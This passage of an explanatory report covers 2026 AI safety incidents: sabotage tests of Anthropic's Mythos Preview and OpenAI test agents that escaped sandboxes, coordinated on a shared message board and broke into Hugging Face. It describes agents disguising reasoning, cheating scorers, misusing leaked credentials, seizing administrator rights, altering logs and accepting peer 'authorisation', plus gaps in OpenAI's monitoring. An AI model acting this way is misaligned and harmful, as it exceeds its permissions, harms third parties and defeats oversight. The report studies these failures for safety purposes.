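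This is encouraging, but 297 scenarios are too few to reveal very rare behaviour. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, finding zero cases is still compatible with a true rate of about 1 percent (3/297), and the cover-ups inside Anthropic were at least a thousand times rarer than that.

UK AISI also tested what models do when sabotage is already under way. A separate model wrote realistic records of an agent starting to sabotage its research, and the testers cut these off at various points and gave them to the tested model as its own history. The tested model could then correct the problem or carry on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and 0 percent for Opus 4.7.

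Mythos Preview was also more likely than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to disguise what it was doing. When it continued sabotage and the earlier history included reasoning about the sabotage, its reasoning did not match its outward account of the work in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for the other two models. UK AISI does not know what causes the difference.

*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, calls the overall result a "troubling pattern". This result is less direct evidence than the test of spontaneous sabotage, because a model may never encounter such a history in real use. UK AISI replies that one model could take over work that another has begun. An agent also continues from its own earlier steps, and the leaked answer shows how a single accident can lead to a cover-up. But the result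 for Opus 4.7 suggests that developers can avoid the problem.

The models may have behaved better because they suspected a test. When asked, all four could reliably tell UK AISI's scenarios from real use. Anthropic's examination of internal activity suggests that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from the company's main behavioural tests. When researchers suppressed the related activity in an early version, misbehaviour rose moderately but stayed below the ordinary rate for Opus 4.6. Awareness of testing therefore seems to explain only part of the good behaviour.

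### Better behaviour and greater risk

Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model up to that time, meaning the one whose behaviour came closest to what the company intended, but says it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compares it to a skilled mountaineering guide. A careful expert can put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients hire experts for harder climbs and experts can take them to more dangerous places. A more capable model can likewise do more damage when it misbehaves, and its methods are harder for an ordinary user to follow. People also give it more freedom and watch it less closely.

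Expected harm is roughly the expected number of incidents times the damage each one does. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often per opportunity as the old one. If staff give it three times as many opportunities and each incident does twice the damage, expected harm triples. People control part of the risk because they decide how much access to give, but they may be tempted to give more when a model behaves well.

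The argument is sound, though the claim that the model was better aligned rests partly on tests that missed the worst incidents. Measures of deception fell by more than half compared with Opus 4.6, and the model cheated less on coding problems that had no legitimate solution. But Anthropic admits that its automated tests do not imitate long sessions on networked computers well, and the incidents happened in such sessions. Outside testers also reported mixed results. These included the sabotage tests and a finding by the company Andon Labs that early versions acted more aggressively than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 when told to pursue only a given goal in a competitive setting. The model may have been better aligned on average and still have acted dangerously in rare cases.

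Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company is fairly confident that the incidents were attempts to finish users' tasks by unwanted means, with no hidden goal. The published cases support this, but it is only partly reassuring, because a model that disguises its work to finish a task misleads its supervisors as much as one that does so for a hidden goal. Anthropic also found errors in its own training, monitoring and security processes, and said that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

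### The later Claude models

Mythos 5 followed in June 2026. In tests, Anthropic found it roughly as aligned as Opus 4.8 and slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview. It still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. Anthropic initially gave the alignment risk as "low" in the summary of the model's system card, then corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the rest of the card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, a less capable model released that month, also rates the risk "very low", but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

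Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raises the rating from "very low" to "low" after the company disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic traced four of these to a partner's test environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet. UK AISI separately reported an incident in its testing of Mythos 5.

Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse so that anyone can use it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed review, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the misalignment risk stays at "low". He tentatively agrees with the rating, but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides such questions largely by feel. The move from "very low" to "low" is therefore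 better read as a change in the company's judgement than as a measured increase in risk.

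## How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, and the alerts that did not stop them

The incidents with Mythos Preview mostly stayed inside Anthropic's own systems, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not realise this until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. By then its agents had been getting around their restrictions for about two months, and its staff had noticed signs of this in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July.

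Most of the details come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also investigated with the safety organisation Redwood Research. They focused on the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, and their scope excluded OpenAI's investigation and remedies. We therefore depend almost entirely on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings.

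### Separate sandboxes with a shared service

The agents that broke in were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to exploit a security hole in software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the safeguards it gives its customers. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public. The other, a research model of similar size that OpenAI never planned to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

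Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access. Agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a service that downloads software packages and keeps copies. OpenAI ran the service itself and gave many agents the same credentials for it. Artifactory was connected to the internet and to agents in separate sandboxes. A security hole in it could let agents out onto the internet, and even without one, agents could use it to leave data for one another.

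The table sets what the agents gained at each stage beside what OpenAI noticed at the time.

| 2026 | What the agents gained | Signal | OpenAI's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8–13 May | A shared place for notes | None reported | None reported |
| 26 May | Internet access | An internal team saw notes and forbidden internet use | None reported |
| 26 June | Administrator rights over the package service | Security alert on 27 June | Staff traced the activity but let the test continue |
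| 4–6 July | Nothing new; they lost their access | Outage, then an alert | Rebuilt the service and closed the known route to administrator rights |
| 8 July | Internet access again, and a new place for notes | None reported | None reported |
| 10 July | 14 Hugging Face credentials | None reported | None reported |
| 11–13 July | Control of parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July | Asked whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
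| 13–19 July | Administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Security alert on 19 July | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

### From a missing file to the internet

The first attempts came during tasks unrelated to hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open without the internet. It could have reported this, but instead it tried to get online through the package service. It failed, but accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that an agent in another sandbox might have the file and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

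By 13 May other agents had found notes like this and were adding their own. At this stage they didn't need a security hole because their existing credentials let them write files, which may be why OpenAI reports no alert. The practice may be slightly older than these stories suggest, since OpenAI's timeline lists a first file from 20 April.

The same day, an agent in a training run with limited internet access looked for the missing file on Hugging Face. It used a Hugging Face user's credential that somebody had already exposed online. The agent did not have permission to use the credential, even though it was public, so this was an unauthorised use of a sensitive resource, two months before the break-in. The agent was only trying to find a file, and the incident was small and easy to overlook.

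On 26 May agents reached the internet through the package service, partly by using information from the notes. In unrelated research that day, agents with limited web access found six exposed Hugging Face credentials, used them to create a repository (a store for files or code), and set up a small program on Hugging Face to relay their web requests. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected with the July incident, but agents in two separate lines of work had now used strangers' Hugging Face accounts.

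An internal team noticed some of this around 26 May, when it saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the notes. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom it told or whether it asked anyone to stop the training runs. Intervening would probably have been easiest then, because the agents did not yet have administrator rights over anything. Waiting also meant that the research model that later led the break-in trained while both the notes and the internet access were available.

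### The 27 June alert and the July outage

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service and used them to create accounts for themselves. By 29 June they could run commands inside the service. The accounts would outlast the tests, so stopping an agent would no longer have been enough to remove its access.

The next day, 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym test. They also worked out that the agents were using the package service as an improvised message board and to reach other systems. This was two weeks before the break-in, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

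OpenAI does not give their reasons. I suspect the alert was easy to explain away because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a network scan can look like a sign that the test is working. But the test gave the agents particular targets, which did not include OpenAI's own network. A person who knows that an agent is allowed to attack one system may be slower to notice when it attacks another.

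The agents kept their access for another week, and late on 4 July they overloaded the service until it stopped working. On 5 July, after another alert, responders found the unauthorised account, the agents' commands and changes to the service's settings, and concluded that someone had gained administrator-level control. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Then they rebuilt the service without the shared credentials and blocked the route to administrator rights. OpenAI told Artifactory's developer, JFrog, about the hole on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

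These repairs wiped the message board, and the agents did not regain administrator rights until 13 July. But they fixed only the damaged software, not the wider problem that the message board had revealed, which was that agents OpenAI had assigned to separate tasks were sharing what they found. If one agent found a new hole in the rebuilt service, the others could soon use it too. To prevent that, OpenAI would have had to keep the tests stopped until it had cut off every channel the agents could share, or at least until somebody had read the notes and asked why agents were writing them.

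According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or recognise the significance of the agents' communication. One team had seen the board in May, and on-call responders had identified it in June, but what they knew most likely never reached the people deciding whether to restart. Such information is easy to lose between teams. A security engineer may see notes in a package service as clutter left by an intruder, while a researcher who sees them may not know that the service has also been broken into. OpenAI later acknowledged that this kind of agent behaviour does not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety or security incident.

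We can't check this explanation against what the staff were thinking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report doesn't include any employee's reasoning. He is right that this is a serious omission, because the most useful thing to know about 27 June is why a sensible person decided to let the test run. Some of the missing records may eventually come out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

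OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". The blog post's wording is more accurate, at least for 27 June, when the responders already had the essential facts.

### The break-in

The first attempts to get online through the rebuilt service failed. But an agent reached a public website just after midnight on 8 July (all times here are UTC), about a day after the tests resumed. By that afternoon the agents had a new message board.

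On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. One of them then tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent got around them using the package service, which OpenAI had deliberately allowed through.

Agents also worked from systems outside OpenAI. They took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online, and used a leaked credential to store files in someone's account on another service. Modal said that its own platform remained secure. In an update to its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services. In two of the accounts, they only read data.

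On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. It confirmed that the credentials allowed changes to files and shared them on the message board. Early the next morning, agents used such access, along with security holes in Hugging Face's software, to extract secrets from its production systems, which serve real users. That afternoon they began running commands there. They went from running code on a single machine to having administrator-level control in several clusters (groups of machines that work together) in less than 13 hours.

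By 13 July, according to OpenAI, the agents had:

- run their own code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face;
- gained root access, meaning complete control, on at least one production machine;
- obtained administrator-level access to one cluster and created a highly privileged process in another;
- downloaded four private code repositories;
- collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, databases and internal messaging.

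An agent also changed a private repository and proposed adding the change to Hugging Face's software. The proposal set off an automatic process that ran the agent's code, but it was closed without the change being released. If the change had been released, the agents might have reached people who were not involved in either company's tests.

The research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks on another worker and copied a few rows of private data into a public dataset. So a model that OpenAI considered fit for release could do part of the same work with the customer safeguards off, at least when it could build on other agents' discoveries.

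OpenAI reports no internal alert between 8 and 13 July, while all this was going on.

### Hugging Face's evidence

Hugging Face found the intrusion without OpenAI's help, when its system for sorting security signals with a language model flagged a suspicious combination of them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole attack to autonomous AI agents, although the company did not yet know which model they ran on or who had started them. By then it had closed the holes the agents used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and begun replacing credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. The attack had spread over a weekend, so the company may have responded more slowly than it wanted.

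A longer timeline followed in late July. Its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), describes about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of these failed (Fortune, 2026), so the number is a poor measure of damage. It better reflects the agents' persistence, and an attacker who can try thousands of things in five days doesn't need a high success rate. The count includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, largely from logs on an outside machine that the agents had been using.

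The two companies' accounts agree on the main points. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face says the agents entered its production systems on 11 July and were cut off on 13 July, the same dates OpenAI gives. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym. The agents also read some technical records of searches. OpenAI likewise says agents took private test data, including a large CyberGym file. Neither company found changes to Hugging Face's published software packages, and Hugging Face found none to the public models, datasets or apps on its site, apart from the agents' own uploads.

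Hugging Face's first statement is particularly good evidence because it came out before OpenAI discovered its own involvement. The later timeline is less independent, since OpenAI contributed to it and the part about the escape from the sandbox relies on OpenAI's findings. Hugging Face also could not see what happened inside OpenAI in May and June, so it can confirm the intrusion but not the account of the missed alerts.

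It corrects an impression left by OpenAI's first account on 21 July, which said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The team did discover what agents were doing in OpenAI's own network on 19 July, but Hugging Face had detected and stopped the break-in six days earlier. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI was unaware for a week.

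OpenAI also said in August that the incident had not affected its customers' data or products. But on 25 September it said that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, which makes it harder to extend that reassurance to its agents' activity in general. *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people or when the agents posted them. The August statement may still be true, because it concerned only the Hugging Face incident, but nobody outside the company can tell without a date for the leak.

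Two people briefed on the matter told Seetharaman and colleagues that OpenAI was still trying to find out everything its agents had done. Earlier in September, OpenAI had acknowledged another episode, previously undisclosed, in which agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The August report may therefore omit some of the agents' unauthorised acts during these months.

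### Another alert, and five more hours

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI's agents had regained administrator rights over the package service on 13 July, and they were still running and working their way further into OpenAI's research network.

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity involving the service's access rights. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from the company's cloud storage for credentials. Just before 16:00, they took complete control of a machine underneath the package service, then gained administrator access to a research cluster. Responders started shutting down ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Much of the most serious access to OpenAI's own systems therefore came after the alert, while the investigation was under way.

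The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Having these credentials was a particularly direct step toward disempowerment, even though OpenAI does not report that agents used them to interfere with its monitoring.

In a separate test run that day, agents built on a different research model found material for forging credentials that earlier agents had left behind, and used it to give themselves administrator rights again. Containment is harder when agents can use what an earlier group discovered, even after that group has gone. During the cleanup on 20 July, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

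OpenAI discovered almost by accident that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI then realised the two investigations were linked. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation. It is unclear when, but the address might have helped the companies make the link earlier if they had shared their findings on 17 July.

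OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all work with that family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped training the model responsible and others derived from it.

### Reasoning monitors that were switched off for these tests

Before the incident, OpenAI used AI monitors to read its agents' written reasoning. These monitors covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not these cybersecurity tests. The company had left its customer safeguards off so that they would not limit what the models could do in the tests. That reason does not apply to the monitors, because a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person need not affect the results.

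OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on 11 July. If OpenAI dates the breach from that moment, the alert would have come before 04:38 on 10 July, at least five hours before an agent shared the 14 credentials. Agents would already have been on the internet, but OpenAI could still have prevented the break-in.

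This is believable, because the agents' reasoning was often explicit. One wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", which even a simple monitor could pick up. But the finding concerns the system OpenAI had in August, after it had studied the incident in detail. In its retrospective reviews, the company used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the deployed system benefited from the same work, it was in effect tested on an incident it had already been improved to detect. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, so it's hard to judge how useful the alert would have been to people already receiving many others.

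Someone also has to act on an alert. The responders to the 27 June alert understood much of what they were seeing, but the test continued. Earlier monitoring would have given OpenAI another chance to stop the agents, based on reasoning that was harder to mistake for normal test behaviour, but the people on call would still have had to decide to stop them.

### The new monitoring and escalation rules

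Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that the common description of these agents as "going rogue" treats their autonomy as the cause and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. The events of June and July support his point about responsibility, since OpenAI chose the shared credentials and decided to continue the test. Most of the changes it made afterwards were to things it already controlled.

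OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the class of Astra, then its next major model, the requirement covers all use with tools. The monitors check the agents' actions as well as their reasoning for behavior such as deception, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards.

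OpenAI aims for the system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and those people can end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the test continued unless someone saw a need to stop it.

Such a rule could have made a large difference on 19 July. If the notification and the decision had each taken half an hour, a pause would have come about an hour after the alert. The agents did not read the 956 secrets until two hours and forty minutes after the alert.

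It is less clear that the rule would have caught the earlier case. OpenAI describes the 30-minute limit as part of its system for monitoring written reasoning, whereas the June alert came from a security tool that had noticed a network scan. The company is also writing a wider protocol that covers security signals, with severity levels that determine who must respond. Its examples of triggers for escalation include attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which the June responders had seen. But in August OpenAI was still developing these levels, and two people might rate a scan during a hacking test differently.

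The protocol will also specify which teams take part and who has the authority to stop a run or approve restarting it. This addresses the July outage fairly directly, because researchers who knew about the message board would at least have had a chance to mention it if the 7 July restart had needed their approval.

Other changes make OpenAI less dependent on noticing a problem in time. It removed the package service from the research environment. It now runs high-risk code in more strongly isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and it is building tools to stop every test of a given type at once. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

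OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut down an agent automatically. This would take the decision away from a tired person on call, who may be inclined to let an expensive test finish. It would also make false alarms more disruptive, and researchers who keep losing work to them may press for a less sensitive monitor.

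## How 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated

OpenAI meant the agents that broke into Hugging Face to work alone. The most detailed account of how the agents came to work together is the METR and Redwood Research investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2022 story about Magma and Alex, now works at METR, as does Hjalmar Wijk. Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist.

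Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent ran on OpenAI's research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The investigators looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90 percent quickly joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but only a small share ever used the board, and those that did had usually been looking for a way to cheat already. The figure therefore shows how fast such a group can turn to a new target, but not what share of all copies of the model would attack a company if they could.

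### A request for help

Some of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible to solve through the security hole that the agent is supposed to exploit. On 8 July an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that it had been given one of these tasks. It had been probing the package service for a way to cheat and had noticed other agents using it. It realised that it could leave messages there for them, and at about 23:00 it posted a short request for ideas. Other agents had started a separate message board about five hours earlier, but PHASEONE10841 didn't know about it, and its own board soon became much busier.

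The request was so terse that a stranger would hardly have understood it, but other agents understood it at once and worked out how to reply. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents needed little context because they were copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks. Copies of one model may be able to conspire with much less explanation than people need.

Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Nobody had planned the group, including the agent that started it. PHASEONE10841 apparently believed that the others had all discovered messaging for themselves, and didn't realise how much it had prompted them.

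Within the first hour, an agent suggested a way to work out the hidden answer to any task, and another later confirmed that it worked. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got the answer. Most of the group's effort therefore went into fooling a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find information about the scorer.

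In the first hours, many messages asked for help. Later the agents mainly passed on what they had found. Among the messages sent from 7 to 13 July, the investigators counted about 37,400 that shared information or ideas, 19,300 that asked a question or made a request, 6,700 that reported results and 3,800 that coordinated work, for example by claiming a job or asking others to wait. The agents also shared more than 5,000 files.

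Explicit trades on the board were rare, although Karnofsky had imagined AIs trading favours against the humans. Agents usually gave away what they found with no clear benefit to their own tasks, and the investigators didn't notice any that tried to use others' work without contributing. Some of the sharing may have been self-interested, since a general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task. But self-interest can't explain why agents passed on their notes when their own runs were about to end.

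### The coordinator and its recruiters

On the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget, so it could work much longer. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes on everything the agents had tried so far.

Nobody had put the newcomer in charge, but it saw that too many agents were duplicating each other's work and reasoned that it should find a way to delegate, "not own everything". It then sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, roughly a tenth of all the assignments sent on the board while it was active. Its share was nearer a fifth on 9 July and had fallen to about a twentieth by 11 July, as other coordinators took over the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that accepted its assignments often handed parts of them to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9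 had at some point received work that could be traced back to the newcomer.

A tenth of the assignments is a lot for one agent among hundreds, but most came from elsewhere. If OpenAI had found and stopped the coordinator, the group would probably have slowed down but not broken up.

The agents also developed customs for working together. An agent could declare itself the owner of a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. When one owner disappeared along with a file its team needed, a teammate announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file from its own copy. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

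Some customs took several attempts to catch on. One agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent seems to have reinvented the mailbox, and others copied it. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing important messages cryptographically so that readers could check who sent them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, though at least one reader acted on a signature without checking it.

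Some of the group's experiments could ruin the chances of the agent that ran them, for instance by crashing the program it was supposed to attack. The coordinator assigned several long-running agents to find volunteers, and these recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. Agents that considered themselves "poisoned", meaning they had already seen the answer by a forbidden route and expected the scorer to fail them, were also easier to persuade.

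An agent called KAM1196A promised to run one of these experiments and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing to lose, because it was already poisoned, and that the result would save hundreds of others. In its written reasoning, KAM1196A weighed its gut feeling that it shouldn't throw away its remaining budget against "continuity and fairness". It decided to keep its promise, although the investigators are not certain that it ran the experiment. A second agent still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it, but concluded that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed.

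Some volunteers ended their own runs. One announced that it would try something that might restart its system or crash it for good, and it never posted again. Other agents waited, expressed concern and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

These agents sometimes gave up whatever chance of success they had because other agents asked them to, whereas a supervisor might reasonably expect each agent to protect its own score and plan safeguards around that. This is limited evidence of self-sacrifice, because every run ends when the budget runs out, and an agent that believes it has already failed gives up very little by volunteering.

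### What the group achieved, and where it failed

A lone agent could not have run some of these experiments, because an agent stops running when it submits its answer and never sees what the scorer does next. With the board, an agent could arrange for information about the scorer to reach the others after its own run had ended. The first successes showed little except that this was possible. Many attempts failed on 10 July. Several agents then helped a recruit prepare a better attempt, which revealed part of how OpenAI's system started the scorer. Later agents used this information to design further experiments.

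Agents also used the board to continue work that others had started. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 asked whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face, and a different agent took up the search that led to the break-in. About 20 percent of the agents on the board were involved in the attack before that agent found a way to read files on the company's servers. The share then rose rapidly towards 90 percent. Another agent, which managed to run its own commands on the servers, became one of the attack's main coordinators, and agents divided the remaining work into specialised "lanes".

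Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of these milestones, even given a very long time. They ran no experiment to test this, and they acknowledge that it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were.

The agents did not achieve their main goal in the period the investigators studied. They built easier versions of many of the programs they had to attack, but the investigators never saw them successfully substitute one for the original. Hundreds of agents searched Hugging Face's systems without finding the information they wanted about the scorer. The investigators couldn't determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

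The agents also got in each other's way. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. Another found that somebody had changed its team's files after it had asked everyone to hold off, and suspected the culprit was reckless or malicious. OpenAI describes how, during the attack, one agent's programs kept blocking a queue that others needed, and the agent ignored their requests to pause. Agents also spread false predictions. On very little evidence, one forecast a wave of system restarts and told a team to get ready, but the restarts did not come when predicted.

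At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. All eleven agents identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by then or soon afterwards. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Activity had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. We can't tell whether the attack depended on its coordinators, because so many ordinary participants stopped with them.

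### How peers changed an agent's judgement

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. OpenAI describes one that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. It reasoned that its instructions covered only the program it had to attack and that it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on.

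The agent correctly recognized that it lacked permission, but then accepted permission from another agent that had no authority to grant it. A six-minute deadline probably discouraged it from checking.

Other agents treated the board as a source of rules. One obtained credentials for a cloud service and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to, because nobody had posted a request to hold off using them. Another recognised that the attack went beyond the intended scope but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it".

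The investigators' AI tools classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or strengthen the group; some gave more than one reason. So most of these agents did not join simply because another agent told them to. But peers had supplied the tools and much of the reason to think Hugging Face was worth attacking, and an agent that arrived that morning could see many others already attacking it. Agents may not mention this kind of influence in their reasoning.

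There is no comparison group either. Agents had been trying to cheat before they found the board, and the one that paused might have continued even without the "GO". OpenAI concludes, fairly cautiously, that its agents "did not consistently distrust goals" from other agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the research model's training in teamwork, which may also have led the model to treat a stranger's request much like a teammate's.

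### Refusals, and the warnings nobody sent

Some agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found one that recognised another agent's work on Hugging Face as malicious and decided to stay out of it. OpenAI quotes others that read about the break-in on the board and declined to join, including one that called it "clearly unethical". It also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI doesn't say how many refused. Among the 533 agents on the board beforehand, at most about one in ten did, and possibly fewer, since some may have stayed out for other reasons.

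More often, an agent objected to one step and went on with the rest. For example, one decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using credentials it had no right to. The investigators concluded that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

One objection did work. An agent had found email credentials in a system the group had broken into, and it considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It worried that this would be manipulative, so it asked the other agents to consent or veto. One vetoed the plan, and the first agent obeyed. Oddly, the agent that objected was apparently the same one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's files.

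The veto and the "GO" both worked because agents that were unsure whether to act asked their peers and followed their answers. Peers can restrain an agent as well as encourage it, but the result depends on which of them happens to answer.

The investigators searched all their transcripts and found no agent that tried to alert a human to what was happening, though between three and six thought about it. One agent decided that reporting some exposed credentials was not its job, and another noted that there was no user to notify. Some agents did warn other agents. One that saw a private key in a log posted a call for urgent containment on the message board. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents altered records of their own actions, apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

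The set-up is partly at fault. An agent in an automated test has nobody to talk to, and it would be easy to give it a way to report problems. But hardly any of these agents considered telling a person, and those that saw no way to do so didn't look for one. A reporting channel would probably have produced a few warnings at most, although one on 9 July might have been enough.

### Six days, 1,300 transcripts and an AI reader

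The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. By the end of the first visit, OpenAI had given them about 285 transcripts, which turned out to contain only around 30 percent of the activity related to the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators then took 100 messages at random and found the likely sender of 99, so they probably had transcripts from almost all the agents involved.

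OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore left out the message boards that agents used in training in May and the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July. It also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not ask the research model new questions because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

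OpenAI also had the right to redact anything that was not already public. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published examples are paraphrases. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also say they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by what they wrote.

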